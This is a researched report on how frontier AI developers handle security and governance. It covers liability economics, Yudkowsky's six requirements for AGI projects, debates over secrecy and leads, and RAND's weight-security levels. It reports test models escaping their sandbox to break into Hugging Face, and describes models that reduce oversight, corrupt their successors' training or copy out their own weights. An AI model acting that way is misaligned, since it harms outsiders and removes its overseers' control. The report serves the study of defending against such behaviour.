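# Security and governance competence in companies that build powerful AI

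## Why an AI developer's competence concerns everyone else

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each starts with a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings. The company feeds the network text, computer code and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips. A training procedure changes the settings slightly after each batch of data until the network predicts the data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long tasks and refuse dangerous requests. Few companies can afford this. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers a company once it starts to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's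 *California's SB 53*, the law classes developers with yearly revenue above $500 million as "large".

Training a model produces its weights, which are numbers stored in a file. A thief who copies that file can run the model without many of the developer's safeguards, such as account checks and monitoring, because those run on the developer's own computers. The copied model will still have its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that an adversary can train that habit away, then misuse the model on a large scale or use it for their own AI research.

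Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, not by programming its aims directly, and it is hard to tell from the weights what aims the model has learned. A model can be misaligned without seeming malicious. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes a model that tries too hard to follow orders. If staying in operation helps it finish a task, it may work to reduce the oversight that could interrupt it.

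Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release and with fewer safeguards. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons to think a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Internal models often have access to training systems, security controls and model weights. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Outsiders have had little chance to test internal models, which are usually the most capable the company has. These models may also help to build the next ones. According to Transformer, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models write more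 than 80% of its internal code. A model that quietly corrupted its work could therefore pass a flaw on to its successor.

OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI in Transformer to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. By contrast, when a car maker tests a prototype on a closed track, a crash hurts employees at most.

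Lawmakers have partly accepted this point. California's SB 53, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk to include cases where a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. But Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that most legal duties still begin when a company releases a model to the public, and they say internal use has no external accountability.

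### Harm to people who are not customers

The economics of accidents distinguishes harm to a firm's customers from harm to strangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this distinction to frontier AI. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the subject. An AI coding agent harms a customer if it puts a bug into the buyer's systems, whereas a model harms strangers if it copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Theft of model weights, misuse by an employee and loss of control would also mostly harm strangers. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would have bought nothing from the developer and had no chance to refuse the risk.

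A company may do too little to prevent such harm if it bears only part of it. In the textbook account, a company should spend on precaution until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Let x be what it spends on precaution, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H the total harm an accident would do. Society does best when x + p(x)H is as small as possible. The company minimises x + p(x)L, where L is the part of the harm that comes back to it through lost sales, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. If L is smaller than H, the company stops spending before it reaches the level that is best for society.

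Suppose a security programme costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It saves the world an average of $500 million a year, so it is worth buying. But a company that could lose at most $20 billion in the disaster saves an average of only $100 million a year, so a manager who considers only the company's finances will turn the programme down.

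Several things push L below H in this industry. Customers punish the faults they notice, which produces some safety. A model that invents facts is hard to sell to a bank, so developers work on accuracy without anyone forcing them. But a defence against a rare disaster wins few sales, and the market works imperfectly even for everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may spend too little because its fees do not capture the full value of a safer model. The paper deliberately leaves out catastrophes, where the gap is likely to be wider.

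Lawsuits are supposed to close that gap by making whoever caused the harm pay for it, but they do so unreliably. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that juries sometimes award strikingly different sums for similar injuries. Victims must also trace the harm to its source, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that incentives to invest in safety are weaker where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

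A developer may also lack the assets to compensate its victims, in which case lawyers call it judgment-proof. Trout examined how a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, would affect each developer. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay, but many of the startups plausibly could not. Trout concluded, with some surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. Some startups have become far richer since then. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

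However, the $20 billion figure reflects what insurers can bear, so it is a poor guide to what a catastrophe would cost. No developer could pay for all the damage from a large enough disaster. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Trout puts more weight on the race for market share. A startup that loses money every month must show growth soon or lose its backers, and it can easily postpone a precaution against something that may never happen. Some leaders also believe that whoever first builds much more powerful AI will shape the future, which makes falling behind look worse than any accident. Safety research has a free-rider problem because one company pays for it and its rivals can use the results. The industry's reputation has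 a similar problem. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned in a filing that a serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash against all of them. Each company has reason to fear that outcome, but it counts only its own share of the loss when it sets its safety budget.

The direct evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk is weaker than the theoretical case. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to get more or much more priority, but this is expert opinion about the field, not a measure of what any company does. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. That figure leaves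 out salaries, and nobody knows what the right share would be.

Even a developer that could pay for the harm might not be able to repair it. A court cannot retrieve stolen weights from a foreign server or bring back the dead. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that misaligned models acting on their own may be difficult or impossible to shut down once they are loose. Liability encourages care through the prospect of a later trial, which is weak protection if the damage is permanent and the defendant bankrupt. Outsiders therefore need the developer to be competent before any harm occurs. The developer owes them this competence because they carry the risk without a contract they could cancel.

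### Security, governance and leadership

Competence of this sort has three parts, and a company can have one without the others.

Security is the ability to keep intruders out and models contained. Intruders may attack over a network or work for the company. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors bad actors might seek jobs there under false identities. RAND, a research organisation, grades defences against the theft of model weights on a five-step scale. A developer must also guard against the model itself, in case it tries to copy out its own weights or tamper with the training of its successor.

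Governance is the ability to make good decisions and to halt a project. It depends on whether bad news reaches the people in charge, who has the authority to halt a project, and whether they would use that authority when a rival is about to release a competing model. Formal procedures are not enough. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge and safety problems that persisted even though everyone was following procedures.

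The value of a company's security and of its power to stop depends on its leaders. The power to stop is worth little if the chief executive will not use it, or if the directors do not understand what their engineers tell them. Strong security can even make bad leadership worse, because measures that keep out thieves also keep out critics.

Weakness in any one of these can undo the rest. If a company has a careful board but poor security, a foreign intelligence service may steal a model and run it while the board is still deciding whether to release it. Good security protects a badly run project but does little for the people outside it.

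### Why nuclear power and aviation are the usual comparisons

Writers on AI governance often draw lessons from older dangerous technologies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear weapons and power, and found that the argument often rests on the size of the possible harm. For a private company, civilian reactors are the closer model. Kierans and colleagues call nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI because an accident could exceed any industry's ability to compensate the victims. The US Congress addressed that problem in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for a reactor accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap made payment more certain but did not reduce the possible damage. Kierans and colleagues also conclude from aviation that complex automated systems become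 safer when companies document how they built them and let outsiders check the work.

Serious accidents are rare in both industries, but the public dreads them far more than it dreads more common causes of death. An operator can run for years without a disaster and learn little from that record about how close it has come to one. One accident anywhere can also damage the whole industry. Both industries have had decades to improve under these conditions.

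The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed 90 of the country's 95 commercial reactors in its highest performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The other five had one or two items of low safety significance to resolve, as Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* explains. These ratings grade performance, and reactor disasters are too rare for a yearly accident count to be very informative.

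Airlines make enough flights to have a meaningful accident rate. IATA (2026), their trade association, counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025. That was slightly worse than the average for the five years to 2025, but safety has improved over the longer term. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* gives one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. People disagree about how far either industry's methods would work for AI.

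### The objection from delay and entrenchment

Heavy requirements also have drawbacks, some of which would fall on outsiders. If AI speeds up the search for a medicine, a rule that delays the AI also delays the medicine, and the patients waiting for it are outsiders just as the victims of a cyberattack are. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment in it, but that a strict minimum cuts profits, which might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments may also see a trade-off between safety measures and progress at home, particularly if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

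A separate worry is that strict security rules may protect the largest firms from challengers. Much of the cost of good security is fixed, because a company needs guarded data centres, staff vetting and a monitoring team whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The largest firms can spread that cost over more revenue. If smaller firms couldn't compete, fewer companies would control a dangerous technology, which is itself a governance problem.

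Kierans and colleagues reply that aviation's documentation and outside checks helped innovation by making companies less uncertain about their legal exposure. This is a better answer to the complaint about delay than to the one about entrenchment, since Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. Aviation doesn't show that strict rules leave room for newcomers, though economies of scale would probably have reduced the number of manufacturers anyway.

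Another reply is to place the heavier duties on the largest companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. This spares small firms, but a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a small company with a frontier model could have it stolen as easily as a large one, perhaps more easily. A revenue exemption makes sense for companies whose models are well behind the frontier. At the frontier, the cost of training already keeps most challengers out, and security adds to that barrier. The objection is strongest against rules that also cover the many businesses that only use or adapt other companies' models.

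## Yudkowsky's six requirements for a trustworthy project

In 2017 an AI researcher asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what qualities would make an AI project worth joining. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to hasten smarter-than-human AI, but he soon came to think such AI would be dangerous by default. He wrote his answer in November 2017. MIRI's staff tried repeatedly to revise it, then published it almost unedited in May 2022.

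*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets six requirements for projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. It grades performance on each requirement from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", with higher grades for some. Much of the document is about alignment, the work of preventing misalignment.

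| Requirement | Token effort | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who opposes the very idea of aligning AGI, or wants one in every household, has power over the project | Everyone in command, including every board member, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff can decline to publish a discovery, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees that secrecy is necessary, and people learn only what their work requires |
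| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | A major government cannot steal the work unnoticed without an exceptional effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders do not openly praise dictatorship, and they speak vaguely of democracy and shared benefits | Leaders commit to a future guided by what humanity would want on reflection, and avoid drastic acts in the meantime |
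| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI will not automatically do what they want | A proven expert runs the technical work with almost unlimited influence, and everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard |
| Sufficient resources | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract donors and researchers | The project is two years ahead of every rival |

Operational security concerns theft by outsiders, rather than disclosure by staff, which closure covers. A project graded "improving" can keep out amateurs. It encrypts its files, and staff with access to secrets sign non-disclosure agreements. An adequate project also screens everyone as a government would for a security clearance, posts guards in the server room and keeps its AGI off any outside network. A government could still get in with a special effort, so adequate security roughly matches the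 fourth of RAND's five security levels. Yudkowsky reserved "excellent" for military-grade protection, but he doubted that a project should seek it, because he saw no good way to ensure that anyone with military forces at their disposal had trustworthy leaders and good aims.

Under Yudkowsky's standard for command, an adequate board would not object if the technical leaders kept a way to erase the disks ready, in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI.

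Several of Yudkowsky's judgements about people and companies are now out of date. In 2017 he believed that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, expected AGI to be friendly automatically. He criticised Elon Musk for apparently wanting, in 2015, to release superhuman AI to everyone. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for a sufficient lead, and that OpenAI was further behind in several respects but had better safety research. These judgements are no guide to either company in 2026. When the document was published in 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in the comments that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six requirements.

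### The dangerous year

The grades for secrecy are strict because Yudkowsky expected the first project to build AGI to spend at least a year in a precarious position. Its system could destroy the world if someone removed the safeguards and ran it at full power, but the project would not yet know how to align the system well enough for even the limited task of stopping everyone else from building a destructive AGI.

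Yudkowsky argued that if the code became public during that year, somebody would run it without safeguards and automatically cause a disaster. Theft by several governments would be nearly as bad, because at least one would misjudge the alignment problem and each would fear the others. Even a leak of the main ideas might let a rival build an unsafe system with a tenth of the work.

The limited task is called a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example is releasing self-copying microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He says he would not actually do this and gives the example to show how drastic the act would have to be.

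The forecast also explains his concern with the leaders' aims. He expected the first AGI to be too limited to defend against an unrestrained superintelligence. Its operators would therefore have to monitor all other AGI work closely enough to stop anyone from building one, which would give them a veto over everything anyone did with the technology. If they had poor values, the loss could be permanent. A mission statement about moral humility would not be enough to justify trusting them with that power.

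### Why a merger takes on the weaker standard

When two projects merge, Yudkowsky gives the combined project the lower of their two grades. For example, if a project that has screened all its staff merges with one that relies on non-disclosure agreements, the combined project has unscreened staff. Similarly, a closed project that joins a partly open one becomes a closed group within an open organisation.

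Merging a screened group with an unscreened one can make a leak slightly more likely than it was in the unscreened group alone. For example, 200 screened people might each have a 0.1% chance of leaking a vital secret in a given year, and 200 unscreened people a 1% chance each. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) for the screened group and about 87% for the unscreened group. If both groups know the secret, it rises to 89%. The project can avoid this by telling only the screened people, but then it has not really merged the part that matters.

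Yudkowsky wrote that similar remarks apply to the other requirements, but they do not apply well to resources, because merged companies can pool their chips and researchers. He himself named a merger with DeepMind as one way to gain a sufficient lead. A merger may therefore give a project more time but make it less secure.

If Yudkowsky had wanted to make OpenAI a serious contender, he would have picked the researchers who could pass screening and founded a new organisation around them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, but not on his terms, and it became another competitor.

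### Recognising expertise one lacks

Yudkowsky considered alignment mindset the hardest of the six to acquire, because people who lack it cannot tell who has it. He adapted the point from Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, who observed that a company without taste in design will struggle to pick a good designer. Managers who see no danger in AI cannot tell a useful pessimist from an executive making empty statements about risk. More cautious managers may think of several ways a system could fail and block each one, yet not recognise an expert who sees that the whole design rests on a false assumption. They also tend not to notice what they are missing. Yudkowsky concluded that a new project started by persuading a rich person or a government will almost always lack alignment mindset.

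In a comment on the post, a reader called lc gave the example of hackers at the US National Security Agency. When the agency asks them to break into a brand of router, even a manager with no technical training can see whether they succeeded. Machine-learning research is harder to judge from outside. lc barely knew how to use the standard software, but expected to be able to convince the agency's leaders that floundering was groundbreaking work.

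Yudkowsky did not think written instructions would be enough, because some of a project's basic ideas would turn out to be wrong and somebody would have to notice before the system failed. He relied instead on particular people he trusted. In 2017 he named himself and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, and would not rule out a project led by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

Outsiders cannot use such a test, because the names Yudkowsky trusts are informative only to a regulator who already trusts his judgement. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, denied that Yudkowsky had any special expertise in how research makes progress, and pointed out that he had expected real AI to come from a small group, not a large industry.

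The named experts have since lost hope in the task. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI repeated Soares's verdict that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". It added that he and Yudkowsky now thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment until it has enhanced human intelligence. If they are right, no project can pass the 2017 test.

A project needs this expertise even if its people are generally of good character. *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard* (2023) describes a conversation about which organisations were fit to build AGI. The author's acquaintance listed organisations that seemed generally trustworthy and was willing to include the author's team, which runs the website LessWrong. The author disagreed because the team worked fast and tolerated breakages, which is reasonable for a website.

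Some parts of the requirement do not depend on knowing whom to trust. Yudkowsky wanted an adequate project to write down the assumptions behind its alignment work and monitor whether they were true. A board could ask for that document and pay outsiders to look for flaws in it. Christiano suggested that people who claim better intuitions about AI should make predictions that others can score. He also argued that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. If that holds for alignment, Graham's problem is less severe than Yudkowsky feared. These methods should catch many bluffers, but they might miss a subtle mistake in a new kind of system.

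### If the forecast is wrong

Christiano agrees that AI could permanently disempower humanity, but he rejects much of the forecast behind the six requirements. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that weaker systems can speed up alignment research before stronger ones become catastrophically dangerous. He also expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error, so no single act would have to save the world. He adds that a company strong enough to carry out a pivotal act could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Andrew Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that the idea harms the institutions that adopt it.

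*Pivotal acts means something specific* defends the idea of a pivotal act against more general objections, such as the claim that heroism never makes a big difference in real life. It argues that rules of thumb like this offer little guidance about a technology without precedent. That is fair, but the lack of precedent is also a reason to doubt that a leak would almost certainly end in disaster.

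If Christiano is right, strong security would still be necessary, because a stolen model could help someone kill many people even if it didn't end the world. But the security standard could rise as models become more capable, whereas Yudkowsky thought a project without full security would fail. Trustworthy command would also still be necessary, since someone must decide whether to release a model or halt its development.

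Christiano's views support a version of alignment mindset. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. He believes this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific problem much less. A company therefore needs people who will take alignment seriously before customers complain, but it does not have to depend on one exceptional expert if many researchers can test and correct one another's work.

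The commitment to humanity's considered wishes matters most if one project will have decisive power over the future. If several companies and governments share power, ordinary restraint and obedience to the law may be enough. Yudkowsky's concern can apply even without a pivotal act. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens next, including whether to give power back to others. How likely this is depends on how fast and how far AI improves, and on how few organizations control it.

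Closure and a two-year lead are much harder to justify without the forecast. Both can also make a project less trustworthy.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

In the comments, CronoDAS objected that secrecy breeds groupthink, and that each additional person who understands a plan might point out a stupid mistake. The objection is especially serious for a project that meets Yudkowsky's other requirements, because its technical leader would have almost unlimited influence and might be able to erase the AI before the board could release it. If that leader were wrong about alignment or had bad motives, closure would keep the evidence from most of the people who could object. Yudkowsky's safeguard is that everyone in command already understands the danger, but outsiders could not check this.

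Daniel Kokotajlo once thought openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he says he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. Under secrecy, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this small group believes to be aligned. Secrecy might not even keep out the main adversary, since the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

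Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which developers would keep the weights secure but tell the public what their best internal models could do. They would publish a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and let employees criticise it openly. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get access to the models under close monitoring. He estimates that ten to a thousand times more brainpower would then go into checking the developers' claims.

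Publishing safety cases preserves Yudkowsky's operational security but gives up much of his research closure. Kokotajlo argues that a foreign government would learn little from a safety case that it could not learn by spying, and little that would help it race faster. That is plausible for test results and the reasons behind a decision, but less certain for a detailed account of how a model works, which might contain the ideas Yudkowsky wanted to hide. In such cases a developer could show the sensitive parts to a few vetted outsiders, though the public would then have to trust those outsiders.

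Closure has practical limits too. A commenter called Ofer noted that researchers can take what they have learned to a rival or to a company of their own.

### The lead and the race

Yudkowsky wanted the project to be far enough ahead of the others that it had time to be cautious. A developer with a two-year lead can choose a slower design that its staff understand, but a two-week lead is probably too short for that. At most one project can be two years ahead of all the others, however. If several pursue that lead, each one's progress forces the rest to hurry, and they may all end up with less time than they wanted.

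Yudkowsky knew about this danger. He believed that DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, had been trying to build such a lead until Musk helped to found OpenAI and set off an arms race. He also warned that failed attempts to create one dominant good project could produce even worse competitors. He suggested merging with the leading project or persuading it to keep more of its research secret, but both require rivals to cooperate.

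A government could create a lead by combining its country's projects. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively guess that this would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project would probably be harder for China to steal from, but it might also make China try harder. They add that a larger lead might not produce more caution, because a country that centralised to beat China could find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment. *AI centralization and the One Ring* also warns against concentrating power but concedes that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate among many developers.

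A lead is useful mainly because it gives a project time, which developers could also gain by agreeing to slow down together. MIRI has moved towards this solution. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives the institute's objective as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. A halt would give developers time without requiring any project to win, but governments would have to detect and stop developers who broke it.

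## Protecting model weights from theft

Running a stolen copy of a frontier model costs far less than training the model. RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). By December 2026, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) put the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions of dollars. A thief would also need the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training), but might be able to work it out from the weights.

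Weights are also easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many staff need to know it. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. Most staff can do their work by sending the model questions, so a company can keep the weights behind an interface that lets people use the model but not copy it.

These advantages haven't always prevented leaks. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

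### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

The team sorted attackers into five classes by their skill, money and time. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords and malicious code to burglary, tampered hardware and bribed employees. The researchers usually included a method only if they had evidence that somebody had used it in a real attack. They also included new kinds of attack that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few secret methods if several experts testified to their use.

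The team estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route, for 190 pairings in all. Experts gave scores, saw the provisional results, and debated them at workshops. The published scores are rounded averages of these informed opinions, not measured rates of success. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

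An attacker can try more than one route, so a company can be at high risk even if each route is unlikely to succeed. If a spy agency tries all 38 routes, with an independent 5% chance of success on each, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95³⁸, or about 86%. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the defenders, but the arithmetic shows why RAND's levels require so many measures at once.

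Each security level should probably stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic precautions such as strong passwords and prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Thorough use of standard industry practice |
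| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Strict isolation of the weights and protection for them even while chips are using them |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, specialised hardware and probably government help |

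SL4 and SL5 differ in how determined a government they are meant to stop. Brass, commenting on an AI safety plan on LessWrong, pointed out that a company at SL4 should expect the most capable states to succeed if they make the theft a top priority. A model that could speed up AI research or break codes would be an obvious target for such an effort.

The staffing figures may already be out of date. According to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic warned in September 2026 that hackers working alone can now use AI to build attacks that once required a state-sponsored group. If ten criminals with good AI tools can do the work of a hundred, defences designed for SL3 no longer stop all the attackers they were meant to stop. But defenders can use the same tools to find faults in their own systems before attackers do. Which side gains more will depend partly on how quickly companies can repair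 those faults.

### A specification for SL3

RAND's 2024 benchmarks described what each security level should achieve, but engineers could not simply work through them as a checklist. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, lists 262 security controls, specific requirements that a company can implement and an inspector can check. RAND adapted them from the US government's standard catalogue, NIST Special Publication 800-53, which many security teams already use. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible.

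RAND says that a company can adopt the controls in stages over six to 12 months. A developer that started from scratch when the specification came out would finish between February and August 2027. Large developers already have many of the controls, so they should need less time. That is still slow for a technology that changes every few months, but short enough that a frontier developer would struggle to argue that SL3 is impractical.

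A company can satisfy every control on a security checklist while an engineer quietly keeps a spare copy of the weights for convenience. Realistic attacks by hired testers are a useful supplement to the checklist because they show whether the controls work together.

### A design for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026, it published a preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's security chiefs and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft focuses on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

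Its threat model is RAND's strongest attacker, which has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's existing network of access. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research software as well as weights, and to prevent sabotage, such as an intruder corrupting a model's training data.

The design starts with a network that has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Developers would use it to train models and run them internally. It could cover several data centres and offices, including remote offices in a city such as San Francisco.

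Within this network, the weights stay in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Any work that needs direct access to the weights happens there, including training, running the model and examining its internal workings. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. The signature lets a machine check that nobody has altered a program since its approval, so a new program that a hacker slips in should not start. Experiments that AI models carry out would run in confined environments elsewhere on the network, so researchers would not need to get every experimental script approved for the enclave.

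The design of a building matters because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a spy with a nearby receiver can sometimes turn back into data. The draft borrows from US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, which require shielding against these signals. It adds shielded cabinets for the machines that process protected models. Entrances have two sets of doors to stop an intruder from following an employee inside. Rules on vetting and working in pairs cover employees.

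An ordinary host computer usually controls an AI chip, or accelerator, so a hacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the chip's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control its own memory and hold its own secret keys, so that weights arrive encrypted and are decrypted only inside the chip. The chip would also encrypt data again before passing it to the host or another chip, resist physical tampering, and refuse unauthorised code.

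Chips on sale do not fully meet this standard. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected part of the host's processor for memory isolation and code checks, and makers of commercial chips leave physical attacks out of their security plans. Even a chip that runs only approved operations could leak weights if an attacker arranged those operations in an unexpected order. To address this, the chip could verify the whole sequence of tasks. Alternatively, a developer could combine many small operations into larger ones that engineers have checked for leaks. This would complicate the developer's software, but it would not require waiting for a chip maker. New chip features take years to develop, so developers have to start negotiating with manufacturers long before they need the protection.

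Traffic between buildings has to cross territory that the company does not control. It would pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw or hidden back door in one would not expose the data. This may not protect against a mathematical advance that breaks a method both devices use. That possibility became more pressing in December 2026, when US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. The officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. But spies can record encrypted traffic and decrypt it later if the encryption is broken, so a developer that sends weights between sites should use methods it expects to hold for as long as the weights are dangerous.

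Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably spot text or code that an attacker has planted in training data to corrupt a model. Their draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area for automated and human checks, but they concede that the best available methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker. They are also unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand a determined state, even with several encryption devices in series.

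Isolating the network also creates a commercial problem, because a model in a sealed network cannot answer the public's questions. RAND's 2024 study assumed that developers need to keep their models available online. Thiergart and colleagues design mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose model may earn more by improving its successor than by serving customers. Before that stage, a developer could sell access to weaker models running in ordinary data centres. If it also ran its strongest model there, a thief could steal that copy without attacking the enclave.

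### Limiting how fast data can leave

The most distinctive part of the design is a physical limit on how much data can leave a weight enclave each second. The hardware enforces this limit, so it should hold even if an intruder has defeated every other defence and controls all the software.

The time a thief needs to copy model weights over a network is the file size divided by the connection speed. Two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 185 days to copy at one megabit per second. At one gigabit per second, a speed that many homes can buy, copying them would take less than four and a half hours.

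A theft that takes 185 days gives defenders many chances to notice it, and the stolen model loses value in the meantime. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts American models generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By the time a Chinese thief had the whole file, domestic developers could have made up much of that difference. The 185-day figure also assumes that the thief uses the whole connection. If legitimate work took up 90% of it, the theft would take about five years.

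This protection is weaker for small models. A thief could send a 35-gigabyte model through the same one-megabit connection in a little over three days. A thief can also shrink a large model by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to four reduces a two-terabyte model to half a terabyte and the transfer time from 185 days to 46. The compressed model would probably perform somewhat worse, but a government that wanted a hacking tool might not mind.

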